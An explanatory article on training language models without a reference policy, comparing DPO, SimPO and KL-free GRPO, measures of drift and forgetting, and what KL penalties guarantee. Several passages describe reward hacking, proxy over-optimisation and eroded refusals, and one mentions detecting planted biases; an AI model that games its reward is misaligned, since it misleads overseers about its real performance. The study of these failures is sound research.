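# What keeps a model close to its starting point when training uses no reference policy

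## Training without a reference policy

After a large language model learns to predict text, its developers train it further on example answers, on people's judgements of its answers, or on problems whose solutions a program can check. A model that learns to score well under some rule during this later training may lose knowledge, fluency or the tendency to refuse dangerous requests, because the rule didn't measure them. For years, developers usually guarded against this by keeping a frozen copy of the model from the start of the training stage, called the reference policy, and adding a term to the training loss that grows as the model departs from that copy. Many methods now use reference-free training, in which the loss contains no term computed from a reference policy. This takes less computation and often does at least as well on the task at hand, but it leaves open what, if anything,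 keeps the model near its starting point.

### From example answers to rewards

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses. For a prompt x, the policy π gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x). The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, and long responses are less probable than short ones. The starting model, or prior, is the policy before the training stage begins.

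Çağatan and Akgün (2025), in *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF*, describe the classical sequence, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It begins with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which raises the probability of given example responses. The SFT model then writes two responses to each prompt, and a person marks one as chosen and the other as rejected. That is a preference pair. A second network, the reward model, learns from many such pairs to give each response a score r, under the assumption that the chosen response y⁺ beats the rejected one y⁻ with probability σ(r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)). The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a probability: equal scores mean even odds, and a lead of 2 means about 88%. Finally the policy samples responses of its own, the reward model scores them, and training pursues this objective:

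maximise E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference policy, usually the SFT model, and β sets the price of moving away from it.

KL divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another. KL(p ‖ q) is the average of log(p(y)/q(y)) over responses y drawn from p. It is measured in nats when the logarithm is natural, and it is zero only when p and q are identical. Swapping p and q generally changes the value. Suppose a prompt has two possible responses, A and B. The starting model gives each a probability of 0.5, and the trained model gives A 0.9 and B 0.1.

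- Forward KL, KL(starting model ‖ trained model): 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) ≈ 0.51 nats.
- Reverse KL, KL(trained model ‖ starting model): 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) ≈ 0.37 nats.

If training pushes B's probability down to 0.001, forward KL rises to 2.76 nats, but reverse KL rises only to 0.69. If B's probability falls to zero, forward KL is infinite, while reverse KL is ln 2, still about 0.69. RLHF penalizes reverse KL, so the penalty for completely losing a response that the starting model gave half the time is modest and bounded.

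*Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) restates the exact solution to the penalised objective, a policy proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β). This policy tilts the reference towards high rewards. If A has a reward of 1 and B a reward of 0 in the example, the optimum puts 73% on A with β = 1 and more than 99.99% with β = 0.1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the reference as a language prior and a trust region, because it keeps the policy where the language is reasonable and where the reward model had data to learn from. Outside that region the reward model is easy to exploit. According to *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), a policy with billions of parameters finds such shortcuts very quickly, and the resulting over-optimisation of a proxy reward, or reward hacking, raises its measured performance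 while its true performance falls.

### The DPO and SimPO losses

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from 2023, skips the reward model. It starts from the exact solution above and solves it for the reward, which gives r(x, y) = β · log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. The preference probability needs only the difference between two rewards, so the prompt term cancels. What remains is a loss that ordinary gradient descent can minimise on a fixed dataset (with x left out for brevity):

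DPO loss = −log σ( β · [log π(y⁺) − log π(y⁻)] − β · [log π_ref(y⁺) − log π_ref(y⁻)] )

The reference appears only in the second bracket. Since the reference is frozen and the data are fixed, that bracket is a constant for each preference pair.

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, removed it. Their loss, Simple Preference Optimization, is

SimPO loss = −log σ( β · [log π(y⁺)/|y⁺| − log π(y⁻)/|y⁻|] − γ )

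where |y| is the number of tokens in a response and γ is the target margin, the amount by which the chosen response has to outscore the rejected one.

| Part of the loss | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Policy term | β times the difference in total log-probability | β times the difference in average log-probability per token |
| Subtracted term | β times the reference's own difference, which varies from pair to pair | γ, the same for every pair |
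| Models in the calculation | Policy and frozen reference | Policy alone |
| Values of β in the SimPO experiments | 0.01 to 0.1 | Usually 2.0 to 2.5 |

The two βs are not comparable. In DPO, β descends from the price of KL divergence; in SimPO it only scales the score.

Dividing a response's log-probability by its length partly makes up for the missing reference. A long response is improbable under both the policy and the reference, so DPO's ratio of the two already removes some of the effect of length. Without the reference, the loss would use the raw sum of the policy's token log-probabilities, and nothing would offset that effect. When Meng and colleagues trained Mistral-7B with their loss but without the division, the model wrote long, repetitive text, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 (a benchmark in which a judge model compares responses with GPT-4 Turbo's) fell from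 21.5% to 11.9%.

The preference losses RRHF, SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO did without a reference policy before SimPO, but each adds a term that raises the likelihood of the chosen response. SimPO has no such term to keep the model close to its starting point, which makes it the most useful case to examine.

Çağatan and Akgün later derived SimPO by replacing the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with an entropy bonus, which rewards spreading probability widely. The best policy under this objective is proportional to exp(r/α), where α is the weight of the bonus, and π_ref does not appear in it. The steps that lead to DPO then lead to SimPO, provided that α shrinks with the length of the response and a margin is added by hand. An entropy bonus is mathematically a KL penalty that pulls the policy towards the uniform distribution, under which every string is equally likely. The derivation therefore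 gives SimPO a theoretical basis but no reason for the policy to stay near the starting model.

### The same step in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning needs an even smaller edit. Most current recipes build on Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which samples a group of responses to each prompt and computes an advantage A for each one by comparing its reward with the group's average. Without its clipping rule, as *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) writes it, the objective is

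maximise E[ (π(y | x)/π_old(y | x)) · A(x, y) ] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The policy π_old is the version of the model that wrote the current batch of responses. Most recipes clip the ratio π/π_old to limit each update, but π_old is not a reference policy because it changes during training. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) notes that RLHF traditionally subtracts the KL penalty from the reward, while GRPO adds it to the loss. In either case, setting β to zero removes the only term that contains π_ref, so the frozen copy doesn't need to be loaded.

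Several primary reports describe training without a KL term. The objective in *DAPO* (2025), an open-source system for large-scale reinforcement learning, has clipped ratios and no KL term. *UloRL* (2025), a recipe for very long outputs, lists the removal among DAPO's changes and adopts it. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of fully open models, calls the removal common practice and cites GLM-4.5, DAPO and Dr. GRPO as precedents; Dr. GRPO is the corrected version of GRPO from *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025). *GLM-5* (2026) drops the term from the reinforcement learning stage for reasoning. (The β of 2 in GLM-5's settings bounds the mismatch between two software engines and is unrelated to KL.) *SPELL* (2025), a method for long documents, sets the KL coefficient β to zero and makes only one gradient update per batch. The ratio π/π_old therefore equals 1 at each update, so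 clipping never acts and the loss has neither a KL penalty nor effective clipping to restrain the model.

The most common reason for removing the reference-policy term is speed. *GLM-5* removed it "to accelerate RL improvement", and *SPELL* cites earlier findings that removal improves exploration and speeds up convergence. *Olmo 3* gives the fullest explanation, stating that removal allows less restricted updates without leading to over-optimisation or unstable training. *Aryabhata 2* (2026), a training recipe for science and mathematics questions, removed the term because the policy and the reference together did not fit in the memory of the two H100 GPUs available.

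Both of the two largest recipes still use a reference at some stage. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning follows a DPO stage, which uses one. GLM-5's pipeline ends with a distillation stage to recover earlier skills, which training for one objective after another can erode. The frozen final checkpoints of earlier stages act as teachers, and the loss rewards the model for tokens to which a teacher gives more probability than the model does.

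*Olmo 3*'s benchmark scores bear on its claim about over-optimisation. The developers extended the 32-billion-parameter model's run from 750 steps to 2,300. Between the DPO checkpoint and the end of the longer run, the score on IFBench, a test of instruction following, rose from 34.4 to 68.1, and the score on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, rose from 85.2 to 86.4. But PopQA, which tests recall of facts, fell from 37.0 to 30.9, and AlpacaEval 2 fell from 78.6 to 69.1. Training can therefore stay stable and still weaken some of the model's other abilities. Without a matching run that kept the KL term, we can't tell whether the penalty would have prevented these losses.

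### Whether the reference earns its keep

Meng and colleagues timed both losses on Llama-3-8B with eight H100 GPUs. DPO took 73 minutes and a peak of 77 GB per GPU, while SimPO took 60 minutes and 69 GB, which they summarise as roughly 20% less run time and 10% less memory. The memory saving depends on how people usually implement DPO. The paper acknowledges in a footnote that one could run the reference over the dataset separately and store the results, and DPO would then need no more memory than SimPO. The reference would still have to read every response once, so SimPO would keep some of its time saving. Reinforcement learning can't compute these results in advance, because the policy writes new responses at every step and the reference has to score each of them. Where training changes only a small adapter, switching the adapter off recovers the reference without a second copy. The case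 for dropping the reference to save time and memory is therefore modest for DPO and stronger for reinforcement learning, where the sampling copy and sometimes a reward model have to share the same memory.

Another complaint is that a reference can weaken training on pairs the policy still ranks wrongly. In an example from Yuan and colleagues, β = 1, the reference prefers the rejected response by 3 units of log-probability, and training has reduced the policy's preference for it to 1 unit. Because the policy has improved on the reference by 2 units, DPO multiplies the gradient for this pair by σ(−2) ≈ 0.12. A loss without the reference would multiply it by σ(1) ≈ 0.73, six times as much. Even a SimPO-trained reference preferred the rejected response in about 45% of the pairs in UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset. This fits Meng and colleagues' observation that after DPO training,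 the chosen response had the higher average log-probability in only about half of the training pairs.

Yuan and colleagues argue that removing the reference policy entirely makes training markedly less robust. Their hybrid method ignores the reference only on pairs where it favors the rejected response, and achieves an average relative improvement of 41.2% over DPO.

In reinforcement learning, how well training works without a KL penalty seems to depend largely on where the reward comes from. One purpose of the penalty is to keep the policy where a learned reward model is accurate, which is unnecessary when a program checks the answer. The recipes above rely mostly on such checks. A small ablation on Qwen3-1.7B in *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) is consistent with them. Runs with and without the penalty scored similarly on mathematics benchmarks. The paper infers that the model did not move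 far from its base, but similar accuracy is weak evidence of that, since two models can score alike and still differ in other ways. By contrast, when Çağatan and Akgün used a learned reward model to train a 2.8-billion-parameter model to summarise posts, every run with an entropy bonus in place of the KL penalty over-optimised and failed to beat the SFT model, while runs with the penalty did well.

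In *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), however, removing the penalty easily led to a collapse in training, and a β as small as 0.0001 prevented it. The paper suggests that the task may be unusual. A β that small can hardly work by keeping the policy close to the reference, because in the exact solution a reward difference of 1 would multiply the odds between two responses by e to the power 10,000. More likely, it damps some instability during training.

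### SimPO's account of why the model stays close

Meng and colleagues argued in 2024 that three practical factors together keep the KL divergence from the reference low, even though their loss does not penalize it: a small learning rate, a preference dataset that covers diverse domains and tasks, and the intrinsic robustness of large language models, which can learn from new data without losing what they learned before.

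Their evidence is a set of training curves for Mistral-7B, with divergence measured on chosen responses from held-out data. They ran DPO with β at 0.01 and 0.1, and SimPO with β at 2 and 10. All four curves are plotted on an axis from 0 to 0.6, and they call SimPO's divergence "reasonably small". A larger β lowered the divergence for both losses, more sharply for DPO. The smaller β gave a better AlpacaEval 2 score despite the higher divergence, so they conjecture that staying strictly close to a weak reference may not help. On the stronger Llama-3-Instruct model, a β of 10 did better, as one would expect if the conjecture is right.

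Similarly, *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Human Alignment with *PO* (2024) reports that its best DPO model had a mean KL divergence of 55.0 from the reference, and its best SimPO model's was 20.7% lower. But SimPO's responses were also 22.9% shorter, and after normalising for length the difference shrank to 3.6%, so SimPO moved about as far per token as DPO did. This is still striking because SimPO's loss has no reference in it, though it may reflect how loosely DPO constrains a model as much as how well SimPO does.

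The explanation is less certain than the measurement. The curves compare values of β but don't vary any of the three factors, so they don't show which factors kept the model close or whether all three were necessary. The third factor nearly restates the result. The evidence also comes from models of at most 9 billion parameters, trained for one epoch on fixed preference data, which is much gentler than thousands of steps of reinforcement learning.

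*SimPO: Simple Preference Optimization with a Reference-Free Reward* reports no collapse with proper tuning, but notes that in principle SimPO could lead to reward hacking, with a low loss and a degenerate model. With β = 2 and γ = 1, for example, the loss drops from about 1.04 to below 0.01 if the average log-probability falls from −1 to −3 for the chosen response and from −1.2 to −6 for the rejected one. Both responses are then less probable, and the probability they lost has gone to text outside the preference pair. DPO's loss allows the same thing, since its reference term is constant for each pair and the loss depends only on the difference between the two responses.

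## Ways to measure how far a model has moved

SimPO's training curves show only KL divergence on the chosen responses in held-out preference data. A model can look close to its starting point on that measure and far from it on another. Closeness can mean a small distance between the starting and trained models' weights (the numbers that training adjusts), a small distance between their internal activations (the intermediate values a network computes while it reads a prompt), or a small divergence between their output distributions. KL measures the difference in output distributions, which is also what a user would notice.

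### Weights, activations and outputs

A weight distance summarises the differences between two checkpoints' weights in a single number, and computing it requires only the checkpoints. The L1 distance is the sum of the absolute differences, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. Comparing activations or outputs also requires running some text through both models, so the result depends on the text.

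These distances can disagree widely, even in a model with two weights, a and b. The prompt is a number x, here set to 1. The model computes an activation h = a·x and gives response A the probability σ(b·h).

| | a | b | L2 distance moved | Activation | Probability of A | Forward KL (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 0.01 | 100 | – | 0.01 | 73% | – |
| Small weight change | −0.04 | 100 | 0.05 | −0.04 | 1.8% | 2.36 |
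| Large weight change | 100 | 0.01 | 141 | 100 | 73% | 0 |

The small change nearly eliminates response A. The large change moves the weights almost 3,000 times as far and multiplies the activation by 10,000, but it leaves the output unchanged because the output depends only on the product of a and b.

Large networks have the same freedom. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, study a family of models that includes today's language models. Under a mild condition, two such models with identical outputs can differ in their final activations only by an invertible linear map, such as a rotation or a stretch that the output weights undo. But they prove that nearly identical outputs do not guarantee that the activations are even close to being related this way. In their example, each possible next token has a vector,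 and the most probable token is the one whose vector best lines up with the current activation. They shuffle the vectors among the tokens and move the activations to match, so that every prompt keeps the same most probable token. As the vectors grow longer, both models put almost all their probability on that token and the KL divergence shrinks towards zero, while the activations stay as different as before. Fine-tuning is unlikely to cause such a drastic rearrangement, because the fine-tuned model inherits its internal layout from the starting model. Still, a low KL divergence does not prove that a detector fitted to the starting model's activations will work on the trained one.

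For small changes, weights and outputs do have a definite relationship. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, use a standard expansion:

KL(starting model ‖ trained model) ≈ ½ · Δᵀ F Δ

Here Δ is the vector of weight changes and F is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly the output probabilities change with each weight. In the two-weight model, a tiny step in a increases KL 100 million times as much as an equal step in b, but the plain weight distance is the same for both. Computing F requires averaging over prompts and responses, so even this corrected weight distance depends on the choice of text.

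### The choice of prompts and responses

When the prompt is x = 0, all three versions of the two-weight model give A a probability of 50%. Someone who tested only such prompts would find no drift, even in the version that almost never outputs A when x = 1.

Developers can use three sets of prompts to measure how far a model has moved. Prompts from the new task are always available, and the usual KL penalty is computed only on these. Prompts from earlier tasks are directly relevant to forgetting, but the data may be private or lost. Developers would most like an average over every prompt the model may receive, but they can't list them all.

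Each prompt has too many possible responses to enumerate, so researchers sample some and add up the divergence at each token. Forward KL uses samples from the starting model, which helps reveal behaviour the model has lost, while reverse KL uses samples from the trained model, which helps reveal new behaviour. *Features as Rewards* (2026), a paper on training against a model's internal features, computes both, using completions from the corresponding model for each.

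The total KL also depends on response length, so a KL figure is hard to interpret without it. Davion and Rui (2026), in *Privileged Context as Drift in On-Policy Self-Distillation*, trained 27 adapters for Qwen2.5-7B and measured reverse KL per token and per response. One group of adapters for a logic task had the highest divergence per token, 4.10 nats, but its answers averaged 5 tokens, so the total was 20.6 nats. A mathematics adapter diverged by 0.09 nats per token and accumulated 40.4 nats over 553 tokens. Across all 27 adapters, the per-token and per-response rankings were practically unrelated, with a Spearman correlation of −0.148 (1 would mean the same order and −1 the reverse).

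### Which measure predicts forgetting

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) looked for the measure that best predicts forgetting, the loss of capabilities the starting model had. Retraining a language model thousands of times would take too much compute, so they built a toy task, ParityMNIST, from a collection of handwritten digits. The network sees a digit and must name any digit of the same parity. For a picture of a 4, the answers 0, 2, 4, 6 and 8 are all correct. Many output distributions therefore solve the task perfectly, much as many wordings can answer a question.

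They first trained a three-layer network on 500 of these images and 500 from FashionMNIST, a collection of pictures of clothes. Then they fine-tuned it on ParityMNIST alone and measured how much accuracy it lost on the clothes. Some runs used reinforcement learning, with or without a KL penalty. Others used SFT on labels from a fixed scheme, such as 0 for every even digit and 1 for every odd one. They used 15 learning rates, two schedules and one or two epochs, and saved checkpoints along the way, which gave about 500 results per method. For each measure of drift, they fitted a quadratic curve relating it to forgetting. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that the curve accounts for.

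| Measure of change | R² |
|---|---|
| Forward KL | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL | 0.93 |
| Total variation | 0.80 |
| Output probabilities, L2 | 0.56 |
| Weights, Fisher-weighted L2 | 0.58 |
| Weights, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weights, L1 | 0.34 |
| Activations, L2 | 0.55 |
| Activations, L1 | 0.52 |

Total variation is the largest difference in the probability that two distributions give any one event. The spectral norm of a change to a weight matrix is the most that the change can stretch an input. All the output measures use ParityMNIST prompts, so divergence measured on digit images predicted the damage on clothing images. The Fisher-weighted distance used images from the old task but still reached only 0.58, perhaps because it relies on an approximation that holds only near the starting point and many runs moved too far from it.

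A high R² in a sweep over learning rates is weaker evidence than it looks. A larger learning rate tends to increase both forgetting and every kind of drift, so almost any measure of drift will correlate with forgetting to some degree. Forward KL stands out because reinforcement learning and two different SFT labellings all fell on the same curve, whereas activation distances gave a different curve for each training objective.

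Shenfeld and colleagues also ran something closer to an intervention. They worked out the label distribution that solves the task with the least KL from the starting model, which is the starting model's probabilities for the correct digits, rescaled to sum to one. SFT on labels drawn from this distribution caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning, which had moved the model less and caused less forgetting than SFT on other labels. So choosing the target for its low KL was enough to reduce forgetting, at least in this network.

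The fit was looser in language models. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, science questions and tool use, and measured forgetting on six general benchmarks. Forward KL on the new task predicted forgetting with an R² of 0.71. They attribute the looser fit to noise in the estimates, which is plausible but untested. They ran the full comparison of measures on the toy network, so forward KL's slight advantage over reverse KL may not carry over to language models.

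Later evidence more strongly supports the view that weight distances are a weak measure. Joshi, Srebro and Malach (2026), in *Tune for Retention, Not Just Gain*, tracked parameter drift under three norms while fine-tuning language models, and found no noticeable difference in drift between the runs that forgot catastrophically and those that didn't. Rounding can also distort weight comparisons. Earlier work had found that reinforcement learning changes only a small fraction of the weights, but Shenfeld and colleagues traced this to bfloat16, a 16-bit number format in which very small updates are lost to rounding. With 32-bit numbers, the same training gave identical performance, and the changes were no longer confined to a small fraction of the weights.

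Activations were a better measure when the comparison ignored their absolute values. Shenfeld and colleagues tested whether random Wikipedia paragraphs with similar activations in the starting model still had similar activations after training. On a similarity score where 1 means the relationships between paragraphs are unchanged, the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 0.94 and an SFT model with similar accuracy on the new task scored 0.56. The lower score suggests that training changed the model well beyond the task, but a comparison of two training methods can't establish the score as a general predictor.

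### From the new task to earlier ones

Even a perfect correlation between forgetting and KL on new-task prompts would not bound the damage on other prompts. A correlation describes only the runs people tried, with their particular model, tasks and learning rates. The definition of KL allows a model to match its starting point on every new prompt and change completely on old ones, as the two-weight model does at x = 0 and x = 1. Shenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot explain why a shift on the new task disrupts earlier abilities, and that the behaviour of the largest models is unknown.

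Luo and colleagues argue that new-task KL can stand in for old-task KL only when the two sets of prompts are similar enough. The next section examines a bound that limits forgetting in terms of a quantity averaged over old prompts and the old model's own responses. The team trained vision-language models on five tasks in sequence, from medical questions to navigation. A KL penalty on the current task's prompts consistently reduced learning of new tasks and did not consistently improve final accuracy across three model sizes.

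Their own method instead restrains the weights that moved most during earlier tasks. On a 4-billion-parameter model, it reached a final average accuracy of 67.3%, compared with 55.9% for GSPO (a relative of GRPO), and kept KL on the earlier tasks much lower. Restraining the same number of randomly chosen weights reached only 56.2%, so which weights change matters more than how far they move in total.

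*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) gives more direct evidence for measuring on old prompts. A strong penalty on forward KL over text from earlier tasks preserved performance on those tasks while the model learned new ones. The penalty worked even when a frozen copy of the model had generated the text.

Later tests of the new-task predictor have had mixed results. *Retaining by Doing* (2025) compares three training methods on two small models and three tasks, and finds a correlation of 0.52 between forward KL and forgetting. But after SFT on its own correct answers to MMLU questions, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a KL of 3.0 and its performance on other tasks dropped by 14.0%, while after reinforcement learning on an arithmetic puzzle its KL was 34.9 and the drop was 0.9%. Reinforcement learning did have the lowest KL and the least forgetting within each task, but a KL threshold taken from one task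 would have been badly wrong on another.

*Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests whether higher KL predicts more forgetting in models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. After training on synthetic news, the correlations between KL and forgetting were positive, from 0.22 to 0.54. After training on biomedical documents, three of the four correlations were negative, down to −0.55. Each correlation was calculated from six models, so it would have to exceed about 0.81 in magnitude to be significant at the 5% level. The results therefore don't confirm that KL predicts forgetting, but they are also little evidence against it.

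In Davion and Rui's 27 adapters, the correlation between drift and the change in accuracy on earlier tasks was −0.188 when drift was measured per token and −0.480 when it was measured per response. Adapters that drifted more tended to lose more accuracy, but only loosely. No adapter's average accuracy on earlier tasks changed by more than 3.0 points, so there was little forgetting to predict.

The most striking reversal is in *CRAFT* (2026), a method for learning tasks one after another, where forgetting fell as new-task KL rose (Spearman correlation of −0.65 over 11 tasks). The explanation is that KL was measured before a merging step that gives less weight to the tasks that drifted furthest. Anyone who merges or averages checkpoints should therefore measure the final model.

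I think new-task KL is a reasonable way to compare runs on the same task, but weak evidence that any single run stayed close to its starting point. This matters for reference-free training because a low KL curve is often the only evidence that the model stayed close.

### Measuring drift after training

Anyone who still has the starting checkpoint can make all the measurements described above after training, even if the loss did not include a reference policy.

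Davion and Rui's procedure is easy to copy. Both models answer a set of held-out prompts. Each model is then run on every saved answer to get its next-token probabilities at each position, which is called teacher forcing. Summing the KL between the two sets of probabilities along an answer gives its total divergence. Davion and Rui always took the most probable token when generating answers, so their figures reflect only one answer per prompt from each model. Sampling answers at random instead gives an unbiased estimate of the KL over whole responses. To measure drift on earlier tasks, Luo and colleagues used prompts from those tasks and answers from the old checkpoint.

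Estimating KL takes little compute compared with training. *Retaining by Doing* estimates it from 100 examples. If two 7-billion-parameter models each write 500-token answers to 1,000 prompts, scoring both sets of answers with both models takes roughly 3 × 10¹⁶ arithmetic operations, or a minute or two on one H100 GPU. Writing the answers takes somewhat longer. Saving the probabilities avoids having to hold both models in memory at once, but with a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the full distributions for half a million positions would fill about 150 GB.

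*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) uses only the 20 most probable tokens at each position. This shortcut is riskiest for forward KL. If training has pushed one of the starting model's most probable tokens out of the trained model's top 20, the trained model's list omits the probability that would make the divergence large.

A high KL also needs interpretation. In one disagreement that this method found, one model wrote double dollar signs around mathematical formulas where the other wrote single ones. KL measures a change in formatting in the same units as a change in advice, so someone has to read the passages where the models differ. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, recommends tracking forward KL on a fixed batch of neutral text and comparing runs at the same training step. It warns that a higher value is neither good nor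 bad in itself.

*Diff Mining* (Kocher, West and colleagues, 2026) runs ordinary web text through a model before and after training and lists the tokens whose scores training raised most often. For a model trained on false facts about baking and computer code, the list included words such as "cake" and "script", although the text was about neither subject. On models with deliberately planted biases, the method found more than a third of the biases without anyone knowing what to look for. It missed most of the rest, even though the auditors had the starting checkpoint to compare with.

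Benchmarks remain the simplest way to check for forgetting, and a few may be enough. Joshi and colleagues wanted to choose training settings that preserved nine kinds of capability. On two further tasks, three benchmarks covering general knowledge, mathematics and the refusal of harmful requests led to the same choices as all nine. Most of the losses were in tasks where the model has to write something, such as code or a refusal, while multiple-choice scores stayed comparatively stable. A check that relies on multiple-choice questions can therefore miss substantial losses.

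These checks can justify rejecting a checkpoint or going back to an earlier one, but they are much less informative about rare prompts. If none of 1,000 randomly drawn prompts shows a changed refusal, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 cases in a million conversations. An average KL is harder to bound, because a single prompt can add an arbitrarily large amount to it if the trained model gives the old answer almost no probability.

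## What an explicit divergence penalty guarantees

A KL penalty in the loss guarantees a limit on how far training moves a model from its reference policy, provided certain conditions hold. The proof takes only a few lines. Training without a reference policy gives up this guarantee, but at common values of β the limit allows very large changes, and real training often fails to meet the conditions.

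### The reward-gain bound

Take a single prompt and write J(π) for the penalised objective, E[r(y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref). To see why the tilted reference is the best policy, write it out in full:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. Solving for the reward, as in the derivation of DPO, gives r(y) = β · log(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β · log Z. Substituting this into the objective cancels every π_ref and leaves

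J(π) = β · log Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is zero only when π equals π*, so π* is the unique optimum. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets π* as a posterior distribution. The reference is the prior, the reward supplies the evidence, and training searches for the policy closest to the posterior.

The optimum must score at least as well on J as the reference does, and the reference pays no penalty. Yamamoto and Kawahara (2026), in *Style-Debiased DPO*, a method for updating a model's knowledge, use this comparison to derive

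KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≤ Δr/β

where Δr is the gain in average reward over the reference. The same argument covers any policy that scores at least as well as the reference on the penalised objective, even if it is not the best one.

A stronger result holds at the exact optimum. Setting π = π_ref in the formula for J shows that Δr/β equals the sum of the reverse KL and the forward KL, so neither can exceed it. In the earlier example with two equally likely responses, rewards of 1 for A and 0 for B, and β = 0.1, the reward gain is about 0.5, so Δr/β is about 5 nats. The reverse KL is only 0.69 nats, while the forward KL is 4.31 nats because the model almost never produces response B.

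### From nats to scores

Pinsker's inequality bounds the total variation between two distributions by √(KL/2), with KL in nats. The average of any score between 0 and 1, such as accuracy or a refusal rate, can't differ between the two policies by more than their total variation. Since the KL on the penalised prompts is at most Δr/β, no such average can fall by more than √(Δr/(2β)) on those prompts.

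With a reward gain of 1 and β = 0.1, the bound allows 10 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then limits the drop in a score to 2.24. This limit is uninformative because a score between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality always gives a limit below 1, but at 10 nats that limit is 0.99998. Guaranteeing that no score falls by more than 0.1 would require a divergence below 0.02 nats. For a reward gain of 1, that means β = 50, at which a reward difference of 1 changes the odds between two responses by only 2%, so the model would barely learn.

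This problem isn't specific to KL. If training raises accuracy on some set of prompts from 50% to 80%, the total variation on those prompts must be at least 0.3. A limit on distance alone that allows this gain can't rule out a loss of 0.3 in some other score on the same prompts, because it restricts wanted and unwanted changes alike.

For rare behaviour there is a sharper calculation. Sort all responses into two outcomes, the rare one and everything else. Merging responses in this way can't increase the KL divergence, so if the rare outcome has probability q under the reference and p under the trained policy,

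p · ln(p/q) + (1 − p) · ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)) ≤ KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The largest p that satisfies this is the worst case. For a response that the reference gives once in a million times, the limits are:

| KL from the reference (nats) | Largest fall in a 0-to-1 score (Pinsker) | Highest probability of a one-in-a-million response |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.07 | 0.16% |
| 0.1 | 0.22 | 1.2% |
| 1 | 0.71 | 9.5% |
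| 10 | no limit | 76% |

A response that has a one-in-a-million chance under the starting model can become certain at a divergence of 13.8 nats. The same calculation applies to safeguards. If the starting model refuses a dangerous request 999,999 times in a million, a policy within 1 nat of it could comply 9.5% of the time.

These worst cases assume that all the divergence goes into one behaviour. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan et al., 2024) notes that if the reward is bounded, the exact optimum can multiply a response's probability by at most about exp(R/β), where R is the range of the reward. With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that factor is 22,026, so a one-in-a-million response reaches at most about 2.2%, compared with 76% for an arbitrary policy within 10 nats. This protection weakens quickly as β falls, because the factor is exponential in 1/β. With β = 0.05, the same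 response can reach 99.8%.

### When training misses the optimum

The formula for J also gives a policy's divergence from π* when training stops near the optimum. A policy whose penalised objective is 0.01 below the maximum has a KL divergence of 0.01/β from π*, or 0.1 nats when β = 0.1. In practice, developers rarely know how far below the maximum their policy is, because computing Z requires an average over every possible response, and the responses that contribute most to that average may be ones the reference almost never produces.

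In practice, a fixed β can be hard to get right. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024), in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, tried the usual constant penalty per token. Once the policy found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty. When they raised the penalty enough to prevent this, the policy never learned anything. They eventually built a network whose output can't exceed a chosen total KL. This hard constraint holds whether or not training reaches an optimum, whereas a large enough reward will outweigh an ordinary penalty with a fixed β.

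Yamamoto and Kawahara also point out that their bound for DPO covers the ideal optimum, which a trained model can overshoot if training continues too long. They attribute a late drop in accuracy to this overshoot, so they limit the amount of training, relying on early stopping as well as β.

### When the reward is unbounded or wrong

The reward-gain bound limits the divergence only if the reward gain is limited. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) study what happens when it isn't. They treat the proxy reward as true utility plus an error, and ask how often the starting model produces responses with extremely large errors. The errors are heavy-tailed if the probability of an error above t shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of t.

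Suppose the starting model earns a reward above t with probability 1/t³. A new policy raises that probability to 10/t, which adds about 10 to the average reward.

- With t = 1,000, the policy gives such a response 1% of the time and its KL divergence is about 0.15 nats.
- With t = 1,000,000, it does so once in 100,000 times, and its KL divergence is about 0.0003 nats.

The reward gain remains about 10 while the divergence approaches zero. If the starting model's probability of exceeding t had the light tail e⁻ᵗ, the same gain would require a divergence of close to 10 nats, however large t became. Kwa and colleagues prove more generally that with a heavy-tailed reward, some policies have an arbitrarily high proxy reward at an arbitrarily small KL divergence. If true utility is light-tailed, these policies have no higher utility than the starting model.

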